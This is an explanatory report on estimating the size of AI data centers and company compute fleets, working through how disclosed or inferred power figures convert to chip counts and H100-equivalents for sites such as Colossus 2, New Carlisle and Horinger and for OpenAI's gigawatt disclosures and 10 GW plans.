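Number of chips = IT power ÷ (TDP per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads multiply to 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 systems, as in the example of the four kinds of gigawatt. Multiplying the number of chips by their rating gives H100e. If the owner has disclosed the number of chips, working backward from it gives a more reliable figure for power. That number is usually undisclosed, so Epoch AI has to infer the chip type. For example, it assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025.

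Based on the specifications of cooling products, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, but in practice the errors have been smaller. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of other estimates, where these were available. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts about 80% of its IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 1,000 MW, there is therefore about an 80% chance that the true value is between 710 and 1,400 MW.

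Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. A wrong guess about the chips also makes the H100e figure wrong, even if the power estimate is right. Outsiders can check the formulas but not every judgment behind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images.

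### Colossus 2, with a company filing as a check

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX had to file a prospectus, known as an S-1, and it gave approximate chip numbers and "compute power" for each phase of the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets "compute power" as the power of the GPU servers, adds 14% for other IT equipment, and uses satellite images to date each phase:

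| Phase in operation by | Chips added | Server power | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 251 MW | 278,000 |
| June 2026 | 220,000 GB300 | 400 MW | 456 MW | 556,000 |
| Total | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

If SpaceX meant all IT equipment by "compute power", the total would be 830 MW of IT power, not 946 MW. The H100e figure wouldn't change, because it comes from the chip count.

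The physical evidence is consistent with either reading. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power plant about 900 MW. Another tracker, Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, lists about 1.3 GW of generating capacity for Colossus 2. An IT load of 946 MW needs 1.32 GW in total at the default peak PUE of 1.4.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The announcement referred to 550,000 Blackwell chips, but only the first 110,000 were running at the time, based on the dates in the table.

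In late November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. The extra 300 MW is about half the growth it had projected for February 2027, when it expects the third building to be complete. The update made Colossus 2 the largest site by power. Earlier that month, New Carlisle had led with 1,037 MW to Colossus 2's 946 MW, a 10% gap that is well within the error of such estimates.

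On November 29 Musk said that a new high-voltage connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power company, would give the site almost 1 GW more power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the TVA has not given a figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Even if the full gigawatt arrives, one can't convert it into H100e, because the grid power could replace the gas turbines instead of powering more chips.

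### New Carlisle, where the cooling is out of sight

Amazon cools its New Carlisle buildings directly with outside air, so the cooling model doesn't apply. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead relies on regulatory filings, chip efficiency, outside reporting and the number of finished buildings. The first seven buildings, in operation since June 2025, have an estimated 398 MW of IT power and 300,000 H100e. One of Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as two thirds of an H100, so this is about 450,000 chips. In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services said that about 500,000 were running in Indiana, so the estimate was roughly 10% low.

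That month, Albergotti (2025) also reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic's model was running on a million Trainium2 chips in Amazon's Project Rainier. The project covers sites in three states, and assigning all the chips to New Carlisle would have doubled that site's count. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) called the New Carlisle campus fully operational in October 2025, a description that is easy to misread because only seven of the 30 planned buildings were running.

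Sixteen buildings were in operation by March 2026, with 910 MW of IT power and 686,000 H100e. Epoch AI also gives the site about 1.1 GW and 700,000 H100e, which is the same estimate with power measured for the whole facility (910 MW times the default PUE of 1.2 is 1,092 MW). The planned 2.2 GW that DataCenterNews reports is probably facility power too, since Epoch AI projects 1,925 MW of IT power for the finished campus, or 2.3 GW at the same PUE.

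Two more buildings bring the current estimate to 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. Epoch AI inferred their opening date, October 19. The latest satellite image, from June 3, shows complete roofs but unfinished equipment outside. Epoch AI assumed that buildings open five months after the roof is complete, then added four months because of the unfinished work.

### Horinger, from moving fans to Ascend chips

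Huawei's campus has nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) leaves out the North zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than the other two and so probably doesn't house powerful AI chips. The four apparently finished buildings in the West and South zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

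A finished building can still be empty, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* looks for signs of operation in satellite images. One image shows water vapor over a cooling tower. In another, the fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a different moment and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings show such signs. The report expects the fourth to start around December 22, 2026, three months after a local government announced that the building had passed its completion check.

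That page lists only 170 MW of IT power for the three operating buildings and 216 MW once the fourth opens. Cooling alone would suggest 286 MW for all four. Epoch AI has evidently scaled that down to 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month lag, to infer which chips were in the buildings. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each rated at 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 older 910Bs, for a total of 81,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The count is at least compatible with supply, because Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March. There is no disclosure comparable to SpaceX's filing that would narrow the interval.

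### Similar power, different computing capacity

The table compares the three sites on two dates, using IT power throughout.

| Site | Date (2026) | IT power | Main chips | H100e | IT watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | September | 946 MW | Nvidia GB200, GB300 | 1,112,000 | 851 |
| New Carlisle | September | 910 MW | Amazon Trainium2 | 686,000 | 1,327 |
| Horinger | September | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 2,099 |
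| Colossus 2 | Late November | 1,246 MW | Nvidia GB200, GB300 | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle | Late November | 1,037 MW | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Horinger | Late November | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 2,099 |

Mismatched figures distort the last column. Dividing the 946 MW that Colossus 2 had in September by its November H100e count gives 641 watts per H100e, which makes the chips look a third more efficient than they are. Using New Carlisle's 1.1 GW of facility power gives almost 1,600 watts per H100e, which isn't comparable with the IT figure for Colossus 2.

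In September, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle were within 4% of each other in power, but Colossus 2 had 1.6 times the computing capacity. The gap is wider between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW of IT power and 108,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 8% more power and 2.6 times as many H100e. Computing capacity at sites of similar power differs roughly twofold, though the factor depends on the chips.

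Each Blackwell chip at Colossus 2 needs about 2,150 watts of IT power, including its share of the servers and network, and provides about 2.5 H100e. Each Trainium2 at New Carlisle needs about 880 watts and provides two thirds of an H100e. Each Ascend at Horinger needs about 1,500 watts, and even the better model provides only 0.76 H100e. Cottier and Bye say US export controls have held Huawei back in performance and efficiency, and Epoch AI says the company is stuck on 5-to-7-nanometer-class manufacturing processes.

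The compute a data center gets per megawatt depends on the age of its chips as well as their designer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 276,000 H100e for the site across town from Colossus 2, which uses a mix of H100s, H200s and B200s and takes 340 MW. The first phase of Colossus 2 provided slightly more compute with 239 MW.

The ratio for Colossus 2 is the most certain, since the owner disclosed both the chips and their power. At New Carlisle, Amazon's count of 500,000 chips in the first seven buildings would lower the ratio from 1,327 to about 1,200 watts per H100e, which would narrow the gap with Colossus 2 but not close it. The newest two buildings at New Carlisle add 132,000 H100e for 127 MW, or about 960 watts per H100e. This is almost exactly the ratio for the buildings planned for 2028, for which Epoch AI assumes the newer Trainium3. Epoch AI seems to have assumed Trainium3 for the newest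 two buildings as well, although it names only Trainium2 as the site's current chip.

A new chip doesn't always lower the number of watts per H100e. Epoch AI expects a sixth building at Horinger to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e in 2028, or about 3,600 watts per H100e, because Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts for less than the 910C in 8-bit operations.

Cottier and Bye's comparison puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which is 81,000 divided by the earlier figure of 1,112,000. Applying the interval for Horinger gives a range of 3 to 13%. With the November figure for Colossus 2, the central estimate falls to 5.5%. Horinger's power would have been 18% of Colossus 2's in September, two and a half times its share of computing capacity.

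### Operating capacity, planned capacity and the record

For each site, Epoch AI gives the power it can draw now and the power it will draw when finished. A building counts toward the current figure once there are signs that it is running or, without such signs, at the point when similar buildings have usually opened. The sites rank differently on the two figures. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene led in operating IT power in early November. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin ranked first in planned IT power, with 2,263 MW, and Colossus 2 ranked fifth, with 1,531 MW.

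Planned H100e are less certain than planned megawatts because they also depend on future chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico had no chips in operation but was projected to reach 1,750 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e there at the end of 2028, or about 340 watts each. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to H100e, the same power would support 2.1 million. More than half of the projected computing capacity therefore comes from expected hardware improvements.

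The record for the largest single site counts operating capacity only. It has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and has changed hands often:

| Date | Site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
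| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

Epoch AI fitted the trend to data through early June 2026. Extended to late November, it gives 1.4 million H100e, about 5% below the current estimate for Colossus 2. The trend reaches 5.2 million in January 2028, but the largest site expected by then from known construction projects, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million.

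### What the tracked sites add up to

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that the 13 sites in the database at launch held about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of the chips delivered by then. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracks held 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

A rough check supports the central figure of 46%. If the world's stock is about 40 million H100e, as the growth of chip sales suggests, 46% of it is about 18 million. The sites' 15.7 GW of IT power would then provide about 850 watts per H100e, about the same as at Colossus 2. The top of the interval is harder to reconcile with a stock of that size, because the sites would hold almost 32 million H100e at about 500 watts each, far less than any of the operating sites above needs. Coverage could be that high only if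 the stock is much smaller or the sites have more power than estimated.

Most of the missing half is probably at sites that are hard to find. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it will have roughly 100 MW of IT power when finished, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and it leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. It also focuses on the largest sites, so its database is much better for tracking the size of the largest data center than for estimating total capacity.

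Including every data center wouldn't be enough to measure AI capacity, because most do other work. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a commercial database of more than 6,000 facilities, compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The database's regional totals for the end of 2026 add up to about 111 GW, more than five times the 20.4 GW of facility power at the tracked AI sites. The paper also reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Converting such totals to H100e would require separating AI buildings from the rest, as at Horinger, and then finding out which chips they hold.

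For that last step, Epoch AI uses sales and ownership data, so a sum over its sites wouldn't be independent of the chip count. Conversely, its estimates of SpaceXAI's chips, and in part Amazon's, come from their data centers. It avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates a site. Extrapolating from a few sites to a whole fleet is also risky. The estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that turned out 80% too high had started from two large campuses, including New Carlisle.

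## OpenAI's fleet, disclosed in gigawatts

A few large sites are a poor guide to a company's whole fleet, but OpenAI has published a total for its own. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put the company's compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Friar gave no chip counts and didn't define the gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the three figures, which it reads as year-end values, into H100-equivalents:

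| End of | Disclosed power | H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1,942 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1,554 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1,090 |

Power grew 9.5-fold in two years while computing capacity grew 17-fold, so watts per H100e fell by a factor of 1.8.

### Which gigawatt, and which chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote it and partly because facility power would imply a surprisingly small fleet. If the 1.9 GW were facility power, a PUE of 1.4 would leave 1.36 GW for the computing equipment and lower the 2025 estimate from 1.74 million H100e to 1.24 million. A PUE of 1.7, the top of Epoch AI's range, would lower it to about one million.

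The last column of the table is therefore probably in IT watts. The comparable figure for OpenAI's Abilene site is about 810 MW, since the 1,130 MW figure also includes cooling and losses.

Epoch AI then estimates which chips used the power. OpenAI used almost only Nvidia GPUs through 2025, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales outside China. It also assumes that older chips stayed in the fleet, because OpenAI reportedly rents its GPUs on long contracts. The mix is weighted by power, so if Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, the first would account for 60% of the added megawatts.

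The power per chip comes from Nvidia's standard servers, plus 14% for other IT equipment:

| Chip | Server watts per chip | IT watts per chip | H100e per chip | IT watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 | 926 | 0.32 | 2,940 |
| H100, H200 | 1,275 | 1,454 | 1.00 | 1,454 |
| GB200 | 1,833 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 826 |
| GB300 | 1,944 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 876 |

Working backward from Epoch AI's totals with these values, and treating all Blackwells as GB200s, gives roughly the following fleet:

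| Added | IT power | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2023 | 100 MW | 108,000 A100 | 34,000 |
| By the end of 2023 | 100 MW | 69,000 H100 | 69,000 |
| In 2024 | 400 MW | 275,000 H100 and H200 | 275,000 |
| In 2025 | 415 MW | 286,000 H100 and H200 | 286,000 |
| In 2025 | 885 MW | 424,000 GB200 | 1,072,000 |
| Total | 1,900 MW | 1.16 million | 1.74 million |

This simplified version is within about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for each year. It also gives 1.49 Hoppers per Blackwell at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's ratio of about 1.48.

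In 2024, the fleet's watts per H100e fell by a fifth because A100s had become a small part of the total. The chips OpenAI added that year were of the same generation that already made up half of its power. In 2025, the figure fell by another 30%, mostly because of Blackwell. Over the two years, efficiency improved by an average of 1.33-fold a year, about the same as the long-run trend for whole systems.

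A fleet's average efficiency also lags behind that of its newest hardware. The capacity OpenAI added in 2025 needed about 960 watts per H100e, 12% less than the average for everything it had at the end of that year. The assumption that OpenAI kept its old chips matters less, since the 2025 total would be only about 5% higher if it had replaced all 100 MW of A100s with Blackwells.

### How uncertain the conversion is

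The 90% intervals run from 276,000 to 485,000 H100e for 2024 and from 1.25 million to 2.19 million for 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that they come from running the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, some of which are partly guesswork.

Two of those inputs affect the 2025 estimate about equally. The allowance for other IT equipment could be from zero to 35%, and raising it across that range would by itself lower the estimate from 2.0 million to 1.5 million H100e. The delay between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use could be from half a quarter to two quarters. A longer delay means fewer Blackwells in use by the end of the year, which lowers the estimate from 2.0 million to about 1.45 million across that range.

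Rounding has a negligible effect on the 2025 figure, but the 0.2 GW reported for 2023 could stand for anything from 150 to 250 MW. Power could therefore have grown between 7.4-fold and 13-fold over the two years. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart and found that they were no more precise than their labels.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides that rate by rental prices and gets 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the power estimate. For the end of 2024, the same method gives 506,000, about 30% above the power estimate. The fleet's size at the end of 2025 is therefore better supported than its growth during the year, which was 4.5-fold by the power method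 and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

### Why a company might prefer gigawatts

Friar doesn't explain the choice of unit, but there are practical reasons for it. Developers often secure power before they choose chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a strategy of securing data center capacity early and putting off the larger spending on chips. When it signs, the company knows how many megawatts it will get but may not know which chips it will use. A company can also add up megawatts from different suppliers without a conversion, and can disclose the total without revealing chip prices or its mix of chips.

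A large number of gigawatts is also good publicity. The Information reports that people in the data center industry joke about "bragawatts". OpenAI told investors in a memo that it had 1.9 GW in 2025, against an estimated 1.4 GW for Anthropic, and argued that this gave it a structural lead (Quartz, 2026).

In Friar's post, the gigawatts support an argument that revenue follows compute. Annualized revenue was $2 billion, $6 billion and over $20 billion in the three years, so OpenAI earned about $10 billion per gigawatt each time. In H100e the relationship is much less tidy:

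| Year | Revenue per GW | Revenue per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10.0 billion | $19,400 |
| 2024 | $10.0 billion | $15,500 |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | $11,500 |

Revenue per unit of computing capacity fell by about 40%. Margins may not have shrunk, because rental prices also fell, from around $3 an hour for an H100 in 2023 to between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100e in August 2025. But revenue kept pace with the electricity supply, not with the number of operations the chips could do.

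### What the figure leaves out

OpenAI's chip mix will be harder to infer from now on. Nvidia's sales were a fair proxy for its fleet through 2025, but Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) also lists AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Cerebras among the company's suppliers. Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD chips. Estimates that convert those megawatts using Nvidia's ratios could be well off.

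Capacity figures also don't measure how busy the chips are. Epoch AI counts chips as "used" if they are available to a developer, even when some sit idle, and it doesn't estimate utilization. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says that how quickly new capacity becomes productive and how efficiently it is used are key questions for the company, but gives no figure for either. It does report that software improvements cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%. The same gigawatts can therefore serve more users without new hardware.

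The total also includes capacity for both research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that the split was roughly even in 2025, with about 900,000 H100e for research and training, and that research had a larger share in 2024. If so, capacity for serving customers grew faster than the fleet as a whole.

The 1.9 GW probably excludes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. These could add as much as 25%, or about 440,000 H100e. OpenAI didn't pay for that capacity and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue from it. Anthropic pays for the equivalent capacity at its cloud partners and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total, where it makes up roughly 10%. This slightly skews comparisons of the two companies in Anthropic's favor.

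### Owned and rented chips

OpenAI owns almost none of the hardware behind its 1.9 GW. Epoch AI expects SoftBank to own the chips at OpenAI's Stargate sites in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas, and Oracle to own those at the other Stargate sites. Anthropic has also relied on rented hardware. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure expenses.

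Google and Meta, by contrast, own far more compute than their AI labs use. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of it was running and that Google DeepMind used 46% of the running chips, which comes to 1.58 million H100e. The 46% figure is largely a guess, based on Google's statement that about half of its machine learning compute went to its cloud business.

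Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest developers at the end of 2025 rest on quite different evidence:

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
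| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts at its own sites |

SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because its parent company disclosed chip counts. OpenAI's is wider, and the intervals for the labs inside Google and Meta are wider still.

Anthropic's row depends on a competitor's estimate, and Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI varies with the unit. It had 74% of OpenAI's power but 68% of its H100e, since Epoch AI believes about half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Spending may be lower relative to capacity partly because Anthropic's chips were cheaper and partly because its growth was concentrated late in the year, which raises year-end capacity more than annual spending.

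Adding figures for users to figures for owners counts many chips twice, once for the cloud company that owns them and once for the developer that rents them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 14.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the five developers in the table used 6.1 million. The sum is 20.3 million, more than the 20 million sold by then, even though it leaves out most of the other owners.

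The overlaps became more complicated in 2026. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Memphis sites by mid-year, but it had rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. It also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs starting in October to Google, which was itself renting chips to Anthropic. To avoid double counting, a world total has to assign all chips to their owners or all chips to their users.

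### OpenAI's share of the world's capacity

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates OpenAI's share of the world's operating AI compute at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. The range reflects uncertainty about how many of the chips sold by then were running. If chips take one quarter to install, 16 million H100e were in operation, and OpenAI's 1.74 million were 11% of the total. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were in operation, and OpenAI's share was 15%. Its share of all the compute sold, installed or not, would be 9%.

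OpenAI's share was smaller a year earlier, because its fleet grew more than fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock roughly tripled. The five developers together used about 38% of the 16 million.

OpenAI's later statements don't extend the series. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports 10 GW, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that this is capacity under contract, so it can't be treated as the next annual figure after the 1.9 GW. Friar's August post rates OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, by yet another measure, its output per kilowatt.

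SpaceX reported a "nameplate" capacity of 1.0 GW on March 31, 2026. Anthropic gave a chip count instead, saying in April that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. One million of these chips amount to about 660,000 H100e and 0.87 GW of IT power. These figures exclude the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rents.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a more recent figure, but in dollars. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If all of that went on rent, it would cover about 1.3 million H100e for the quarter at $2 an hour each, or almost 2 million at $1.30.

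## A ten-gigawatt plan set against the existing stock

OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. On September 22 of that year, OpenAI and Nvidia had announced a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. The AI chips in Epoch AI's first count of the world's stock, published in January 2026, had a combined TDP of just over 10 GW. The plan amounts to between 2% and 146% of the world's AI computing capacity, depending on the kind of power, the chips and the date assumed, so the two 10 GW figures alone don't show that it would double that capacity.

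### The letter of intent and what followed

The first gigawatt would start running in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell, according to NVIDIA (2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. The full amount would average $10 billion per gigawatt, about a third of what Epoch AI assumes a gigawatt of facility power costs to build. The plan had no completion date, and Huang called it only "the first 10 gigawatts" in a television interview, according to Salian's *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’*.

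The announcement doesn't define the gigawatt either. It refers to both "10 gigawatts of AI data centers", which suggests facility power, and "10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems", which suggests IT power.

Huang gave a further clue in the same interview by equating 10 GW with four or five million GPUs, or 2,000 to 2,500 watts per GPU. TweakTown's *OpenAI and NVIDIA's new AI project requires 4-5 million GPUs* quotes him as saying this was "approximately, in one project, what we shipped all year this year". A GB300 needs about 2,216 watts of IT power, so 10 GW of IT power would run 4.5 million of them, in the middle of Huang's range. If the 10 GW also had to cover cooling and losses, at a peak PUE of 1.4, it would run only 3.2 million.

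This reading assumes that Huang was counting packages. A month later he counted dies, and by that count Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwells through October, nearly all of them in 2025. His figure of four or five million for the whole year would be too low if it also counted dies. Packages and IT power fit Huang's remarks best, but the evidence is weak because the plan is for Rubin chips, whose power needs differ from Blackwell's. It is therefore safer to work out both readings.

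Nvidia and OpenAI expected to settle the details within weeks, but in December 2025 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, Huang said of the $100 billion that "it was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest one step at a time (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that the investment became a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026. If Nvidia had paid the original $100 billion in equal steps for each of the ten gigawatts, OpenAI would have received $30 billion after deploying three.

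Tech Times expected Vera Rubin systems to ship to OpenAI in the fall of 2026, and Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. Chips usually take about a quarter to install, so a full gigawatt of them looks unlikely to be running by the end of the year.

In August 2026 the two companies announced a project of similar size, the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio (NVIDIA, 2026). OpenAI will be the customer for 8 GW of IT power, and Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI hardware. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia is providing credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW and has an option on the remaining 3.75 GW.

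The Ohio campus is the closest thing to a successor to the letter of intent, though neither company presents it as a way of carrying out the letter. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 MW, a tenth of the total, in 2028 and the rest by 2032. Development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing, and OpenAI will start paying only when finished capacity is available to lease.

### Stargate's target of 10 GW

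OpenAI has another 10 GW figure, which overlaps with Nvidia's. When it announced Stargate with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025, it committed to securing 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. That September, OpenAI (2025) put the project at nearly 7 GW, counting Abilene, five new sites and its work with the cloud company CoreWeave. It expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of 2025.

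In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 GW, counting contracted capacity rather than running machines. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI had contracted three of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including two from Amazon. It must therefore have had about 7 GW under contract at the end of January, hardly more than in September. The target may also have become easier to meet, because by then Stargate was what Bloomberg called a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans. Over the same period OpenAI turned down an expansion at Abilene, paused a project in the United Kingdom and dropped one in Norway.

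The plans for Stargate's main US sites are more concrete. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven sites with about 9.3 GW of planned facility power in total, most of it due at the end of 2028. Abilene is the only one known to be running. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put its capacity at 1.02 million H100e and 824 MW of IT power, which corresponds to about 1.15 GW of facility power, or about an eighth of the planned total.

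The other large sites were still under construction in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* showed no IT power online in July, and the New Mexico site had none either. In November, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027 after the US elections. Three of the seven sites are in Texas, where the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to pause all data center permits until new rules were in place.

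Stargate's 10 GW and Nvidia's 10 GW overlap, so they can't be added to get 20 GW. Stargate's figure is for sites and contracts, while Nvidia's is for hardware, and Nvidia chips fill Stargate's buildings at Abilene. The calculations below use a single 10 GW plan, which could be either one.

### Why 10 GW wouldn't double the stock

The planned 10 GW includes at least the servers and perhaps the whole site, while the existing 10 GW covers only the chips. Dividing one by the other gives 100%, but this is not a like-for-like comparison.

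If the plan's 10 GW refers to facility power, the plan equals about half the existing stock. By the rule of thumb that facility power is twice the TDP, the existing chips need about 20 GW of facility power. By the same rule, the plan would support about 5 GW of chips, compared with the existing 10 GW.

The dates don't match either. The 10 GW of TDP belongs to a stock of 15 to 16 million H100e, and by the end of 2025 the stock had reached about 20 million. Most of the additional 4 million or so were Blackwells and recent TPUs, at around 500 watts of TDP per H100e, or 2 GW in all. That brings the stock at the end of 2025 to about 12 GW of TDP:

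| Kind of power | Factor on chip TDP | Stock, end of 2025 | The 10 GW plan as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility, by the rule of thumb | 2.00 | 24 GW | 42% |
| Facility, with the GB200 factors | 2.44 | 29 GW | 34% |
| IT | 1.74 | 21 GW | 48% |

Compared in the same units and at the same date, the plan would increase the power that the world's AI hardware needs by between a third and a half. If the 10 GW refers only to IT power, the plan is larger, because cooling and power losses are extra.

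SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build at least 10 GW of power generation for the PORTS-Pike campus. NVIDIA equates that generation with 8 GW of IT power, of which only about 4.6 GW would reach the AI chips, based on the GB200 factors. Comparing the 10 GW of generation with the total TDP of the world's AI chips would therefore overstate the campus's relative size by more than a factor of two.

Figures for Stargate's Shackelford County site span a similar range. Its developer, Vantage, gives 1.4 GW of IT power, and Epoch AI estimates 2 GW for the whole facility because the site has hot summers and closed-loop cooling, which uses more energy than evaporative cooling. Thomas (2026), in Cleanview's newsletter, reports that the state has permitted 620 gas engines there with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW. The permitted capacity is 1.8 times the IT power, probably in part because a campus that runs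 on its own engines needs spares.

Totals for several sites can mix these definitions. Epoch AI notes that companies haven't reported power consistently across the Stargate sites, so it had to convert some of the figures from IT to facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, its total of 9.3 GW of facility power would be 6.6 GW of IT power. A sum of unconverted figures could fall between the two.

### The plan in H100-equivalents

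Power alone can't show how much computing the plan would provide. For that, one divides the 10 GW by the watts needed per H100e.

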